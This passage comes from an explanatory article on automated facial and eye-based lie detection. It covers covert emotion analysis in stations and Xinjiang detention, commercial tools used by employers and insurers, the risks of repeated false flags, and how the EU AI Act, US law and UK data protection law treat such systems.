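The Méndez Principles, which an international group of experts published in 2021, recommend this general approach for all official questioning. They call for interviewers to seek accurate information rather than a confession, build rapport, ask open questions and respect legal safeguards such as access to a lawyer. A 2014 meta-analysis by Christian Meissner and colleagues supports this approach. In laboratory experiments, information-gathering interviews produced at least as many true confessions as accusatory interviews, and fewer false confessions. In real police interviews, both styles were associated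 with more confessions than direct questioning, but the researchers could not tell how many of those confessions were true.

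## What other harms can follow, and what does the law allow?

Facial analysis needs only a video, so it can be used on people who, unlike a suspect in a police interview, don't know that anyone is judging them. A polygraph can't be used this way because its sensors have to touch the body. Companies also offer employers, insurers, lenders and sales teams tools that analyse faces, eyes and voices. Much of the public information about these uses comes from advertising or a single witness, and many of the tools are meant to read emotions rather than detect lies.

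### Analysis without people's knowledge

In one well-documented case, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks and largest stations, held camera trials in stations using Amazon software that can estimate people's age, sex and emotions. WIRED reported on the trials in 2024, using documents obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. According to the documents, the results could be used to measure passengers' satisfaction and increase advertising income. It isn't clear how widely the emotion analysis was used, and the trials weren't meant to detect lies.

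Reports from China are more serious but harder to check. In 2021, the BBC interviewed a software engineer who said he had installed emotion-detection cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He said officers strapped people into restraint chairs while the program analysed small changes in their faces. It then drew a pie chart in which red stood for a negative or anxious state of mind. The engineer showed photographs of five Uyghur detainees and said the police had tested the program on them. He remained anonymous, and the evidence for his account is largely his own testimony.

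Other evidence makes his account more plausible without confirming it. *Emotional Entanglement*, a 2021 report by ARTICLE 19, examined 27 companies in China's emotion-recognition market and found that they promoted the technology to police for uses including interrogation. One company, Taigusys, told The Guardian that its systems were running in about 300 prisons and detention centres. Chinese police have probably tried such tools, but these reports don't show how accurate the results are or how often officers rely on them.

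### Tools for employers, insurers and lenders

EyeDetect, a commercial lie detector, tracks the eyes instead of facial muscles. According to The Intercept, its maker, Converus, advertises that American police agencies use it in hiring and that companies in Latin America use it for loss prevention. A Christian counselling service in Texas uses it on couples after an affair. Converus says that a newer version is 90% accurate, and that a study of more than 300 people found no significant difference in eye responses between the laboratory and the field. But a member of the company's advisory board said in 2020 that he didn't use the system, because the data came mostly from one laboratory and other researchers had yet to replicate the results.

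Companies often scale back their claims about facial analysis when questioned. In 2021, the American insurer Lemonade wrote on Twitter that its software picked up "non-verbal cues" of fraud in the videos customers send with their claims. After public criticism, it deleted the posts, called the phrase a poor choice of words, and said it used facial recognition only to catch people making claims under several names. The Chinese financial group Ping An has said that it looks for micro-expressions while loan applicants answer questions on video, but most of the information about how well this works comes from the company itself.

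HireVue, which runs automated job interviews, used to score applicants partly by analysing their faces. It announced in 2021 that it had stopped, because its research showed that the visual analysis added little to the analysis of what applicants said. Uniphore, a software company, has sold a program that analyses customers' faces and voices during video sales calls to detect interest rather than lies. Andrews and colleagues describe a tool whose makers tell defence contractors that it can predict "bingo playing", terrorism and paedophilia.

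### What happens when the result is wrong?

If detectives accuse the man in the earlier example of being at the warehouse, he can look for a receipt, a witness or a phone record, but he has no similar evidence to look for if they accuse him of raising his chin when he answered. He could ask how the program reached its score of 0.62, but a neural network may not produce an explanation that he or the detectives can check. If the analysis was covert, he won't know that there is anything to explain.

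People with unusually still faces, some autistic people and others whose manner looks unfamiliar would be wrongly flagged as lying more often than other people. A lender that turned them away would probably never find out that they had told the truth, because it would have no repayment record to compare with the score.

Keeping scores makes the problem worse. Suppose a program wrongly flags 8% of honest people, and five organisations use it on the same person over several years. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be:

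1 − 0.92⁵ = 0.34, or 34%

A facial program tends to misjudge the same people repeatedly, so fewer people would collect a false flag than if its errors were independent, but some would collect five. All five would look like separate pieces of evidence to an investigator who found them in a database.

A wrong idea about how liars look can also affect more people when it is built into a program, because the program applies it wherever it is used and not just in one detective's cases.

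### What if it worked?

A perfect lie detector could clear innocent suspects, expose dangerous ones, and let people with no other evidence prove that they were telling the truth. But it would also give whoever used it access to things that people are entitled to keep private.

Some lies are lawful, and a few protect a legal right. German labour courts, for example, allow a job applicant to lie when an employer asks an improper question, such as whether she is pregnant. If she could only refuse to answer, her refusal would reveal the answer. A working lie detector would remove that protection. It would also help a government find a journalist's source or test its citizens' loyalty, and greater accuracy would make it more useful for these purposes.

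The right to silence is also at risk, because facial analysis can be used on a suspect who says nothing. In the South Korean gift-card experiment, participants looked at pictures of three cards and denied hiding each one. Police could similarly show a silent suspect pictures of three knives and watch his face for a reaction. He could turn away, but officers might take that as a sign of guilt.

The law hasn't settled whether analyzing a suspect's facial reactions violates his right not to incriminate himself, because courts usually distinguish between making a suspect speak and taking physical evidence from him. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights said that the right doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood. A suspect's face exists independently of his will, but his reaction to a picture of a knife, for example,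 exists only because the police showed it to him. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court allowed a compulsory blood test but remarked that a lie detector that measures bodily changes during questioning may be drawing out testimony. Neither case involved facial analysis.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", meaning they are lawful only if their makers and users meet certain requirements. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes lie detectors for the police and for border, visa and asylum authorities. They are listed as "polygraphs or similar tools", in point 6(b) for policing and point 7(a) for migration.

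The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave little doubt that this wording covers faces. They name software that analyses "facial micro-expressions to assess the credibility of answers during an interrogation" as an example of point 6(b). They also close two possible ways out:

- **Human review.** A maker can't avoid the high-risk class just by having a person take the final decision, as the guard did in iBorderCtrl.
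- **Splitting the software.** A program that only cleans up a video and marks points on the face may be exempt, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page on the Commission's help site. But if that program feeds a second one that scores credibility, the Commission's draft treats the two as a single system.

Emotion recognition is a separate high-risk use under point 1(c). The Act defines it as identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the voice. Counting how often a newsreader smiles doesn't qualify unless the system also infers from the smiles that she is happy. The Commission's draft lists limited reliability and limited generalisability among the technology's main shortcomings.

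The ban is much narrower. Article 5(1)(f) forbids AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also covers recruitment and probation, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. An employer can't use the safety exception to detect theft, because the Commission takes "safety" to mean life and health, not property. Oddly, the Act would let a police force use emotion-recognition software on a suspect but not on someone applying to become an officer.

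### What applies now, and what has to wait

The high-risk requirements were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its publisher has since updated. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the existing bans and the transparency rules kept their dates.

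| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for lie detectors and emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 |
| The same requirements for older systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

So in December 2026, a European police force that wanted to buy a facial lie detector would not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The last row of the table could extend this period. If a maker lawfully sells one unit before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same model unchanged, and public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A system sold before that date and meant only for private companies has no deadline unless its design changes significantly.

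The duty to tell people also has an exception where the law permits emotion recognition for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, which is where covert lie detection is most likely.

Once the requirements apply, makers will have to document the system, manage its risks, use suitable training data and provide for human oversight. Under these rules, iBorderCtrl's developers would have had to produce much of what was missing, including accuracy figures. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum. Makers of police and border lie detectors also check their own compliance, with no outside assessor. A company could therefore follow every step and still sell a detector that does little better than chance, as long as it said so in the instructions.

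Being on the high-risk list doesn't make a lie detector lawful either. Annex III covers these tools only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other laws, including data protection law and national rules of evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 1998 that the usual kind of polygraph test is completely unsuitable as evidence, and a court that took this view would be unlikely to accept a facial version. The contents list of the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* shows that the Act also excludes national security, defence, and research and development. An intelligence service could therefore use a facial lie detector without following the Act.

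### Does the label "deceptive" escape the rules?

A company might sell a program that reports only "deceptive" or "truthful" and never mentions fear or anger. This wouldn't change how the Act applies to police and border authorities, because it names lie detectors directly, but it could greatly change how the Act applies to private users.

The workplace ban mentions emotions but not intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside it. The law firm Freshfields, however, points out that the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to intentions. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

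Even if the Commission is right, "deceptive" doesn't clearly describe an intention. There is a good argument that it does, since a lie by definition involves an intention to mislead. But the Commission weakens this argument in its own draft by saying that lie detectors serve a different purpose from emotion recognition because they infer deception, not emotional states. It adds that a lie detector may count as both if it uses fear as a sign of lying. The maker of a neural network that produces a verdict directly from pictures could reply that the network doesn't measure fear.

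If this argument exempted an employer's program from the ban, the program would probably still be high-risk, because Annex III also covers AI for selecting job applicants. A program like the one that estimated how much Taiwanese applicants had embellished their answers would then be legal in the EU, but from December 2027 it would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

The gap is wider for lenders and insurers. Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud, and a lender could easily describe a lie detector as a fraud check. It also covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for a stolen car. In both cases, whether the program was high-risk could depend entirely on whether deception counted as an emotion or intention. General data protection law would still apply, so customers could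 at least ask for their scores.

### The United States

American law is strictest about private employers. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most of them to require or even suggest a lie detector test. Its definition of a lie detector includes the polygraph and any "similar device" used for giving "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". A program that labels applicants as deceptive seems to fit, although an employer might argue that software on an ordinary laptop isn't a device like a polygraph. An American employer is therefore more likely to break the law by using a program that reports "deceptive" than one that reports "nervous", while the reverse is true in Europe.

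The Act lets some private employers use polygraphs in special cases, such as when investigating a theft in which they reasonably suspect a particular employee. These exceptions cover only polygraphs, so a facial system wouldn't qualify. But the Act doesn't cover federal, state or local governments as employers, so police departments can test recruits. It also doesn't protect borrowers, customers or people making insurance claims. Russ Warner, a member of Converus's management team, told The Intercept that government directives allowed federal agencies to use only the polygraph for assessing credibility, and that the company was lobbying to change them.

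Some states impose further requirements. Illinois requires employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how it works and get their consent. Another Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before scanning the geometry of someone's face. Maryland requires employers to get a signed waiver before using facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview.

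Massachusetts has its own ban on lie detectors in employment. Brendan Baker, a job applicant, sued the pharmacy chain CVS under it, claiming that the company had used HireVue interviews and software that analysed facial expressions to judge applicants' integrity. In 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties then settled, so the court never decided whether such software counts as a lie detector under the state's law.

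In criminal trials, the main barrier is the test for scientific evidence, which itself began with a lie detector. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted to use a deception test based on blood pressure. The court refused, because the method had not gained general acceptance among scientists. Some states still use this test. Federal courts follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which tells judges to consider:

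- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether scientists generally accept it

A facial lie detector would do poorly on most of these criteria. Researchers can test it and have published many results, but its error rate with real suspects is unknown, and many psychologists reject the theory behind it. Courts usually exclude polygraph evidence too. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excluded all polygraph evidence. New Mexico generally admits it, and some other states do if both sides agree.

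Even if a court excludes a facial-analysis score from trial, interrogators could use the score to help get a confession that the jury would hear. In a similar case involving a polygraph, *Wyrick v. Fields* (1982), an Army investigator told a soldier accused of rape that his test had shown some deceit, and asked him to explain. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use his answer because he had waived his right to silence before the test.

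### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the main limits come from data protection law. In October 2022, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations against using emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said the office had yet to see any such technology that met the legal requirements. The regulator was also concerned that systems that don't work well may discriminate against some groups.

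This was a warning, not a ban. The strictest rules on biometric data apply only when an organisation uses the data to identify someone, so a program that judged a stranger's honesty without identifying him could fall outside them. It would still have to meet the general rules on fairness, accuracy and openness.

Britain uses polygraphs on some people who have left prison, including serious sex offenders under supervision. The authorities act on the results of this doubtful test, but the law forbids prosecutors to use the results against them in a criminal trial.

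### A ban or regulated use?

Supporters of a ban want the EU's workplace rule to cover the police and borders too. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on inferring emotions, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as health. Verfassungsblog, a legal site, points out that the AI Act describes people at borders as often particularly vulnerable, yet bans none of the systems it lists for migration. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports similar criticism from an anonymous EU civil servant, who gave iBorderCtrl as an example.

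The reasoning behind the workplace ban also supports banning automated facial-expression analysis in policing and asylum cases. The workplace ban is meant to protect people who can't easily refuse because someone else has power over them. Asylum seekers and suspects in custody are less able to refuse than most office workers, and they have far more to lose. A ban would also be easier to enforce than a requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, and it would stop police forces from buying systems before looking for evidence that they work, as happened with behavioural screening at American airports.

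Those who prefer regulation reply that officers already judge people's faces, usually badly, and that a ban on software would leave those judgements in place. If researchers found a method that worked, a ban might prevent it from clearing an innocent suspect. Regulators could instead demand good evidence before any sale, as they do for medicines. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told The Intercept that in security, by contrast, anyone who claims to have a working method can get a government contract.

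The comparison with medicines supports the critics for now. A new drug stays off the market until its maker has shown that it works, and on present evidence a facial lie detector would not meet that standard. A ban on using its scores to make decisions about people would therefore have few drawbacks today, and lawmakers could lift it if the evidence changed.

Such a ban wouldn't have to stop research. The AI Act already allows police systems to be tested under real conditions without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must not harm the participants, and the researchers must delete the participants' personal data afterwards. Under similar rules, researchers could run a detector on real interviews and hide every score from the investigators until the cases were over. Nobody would face an accusation because of the software, and the researchers could compare its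 scores with the other evidence.
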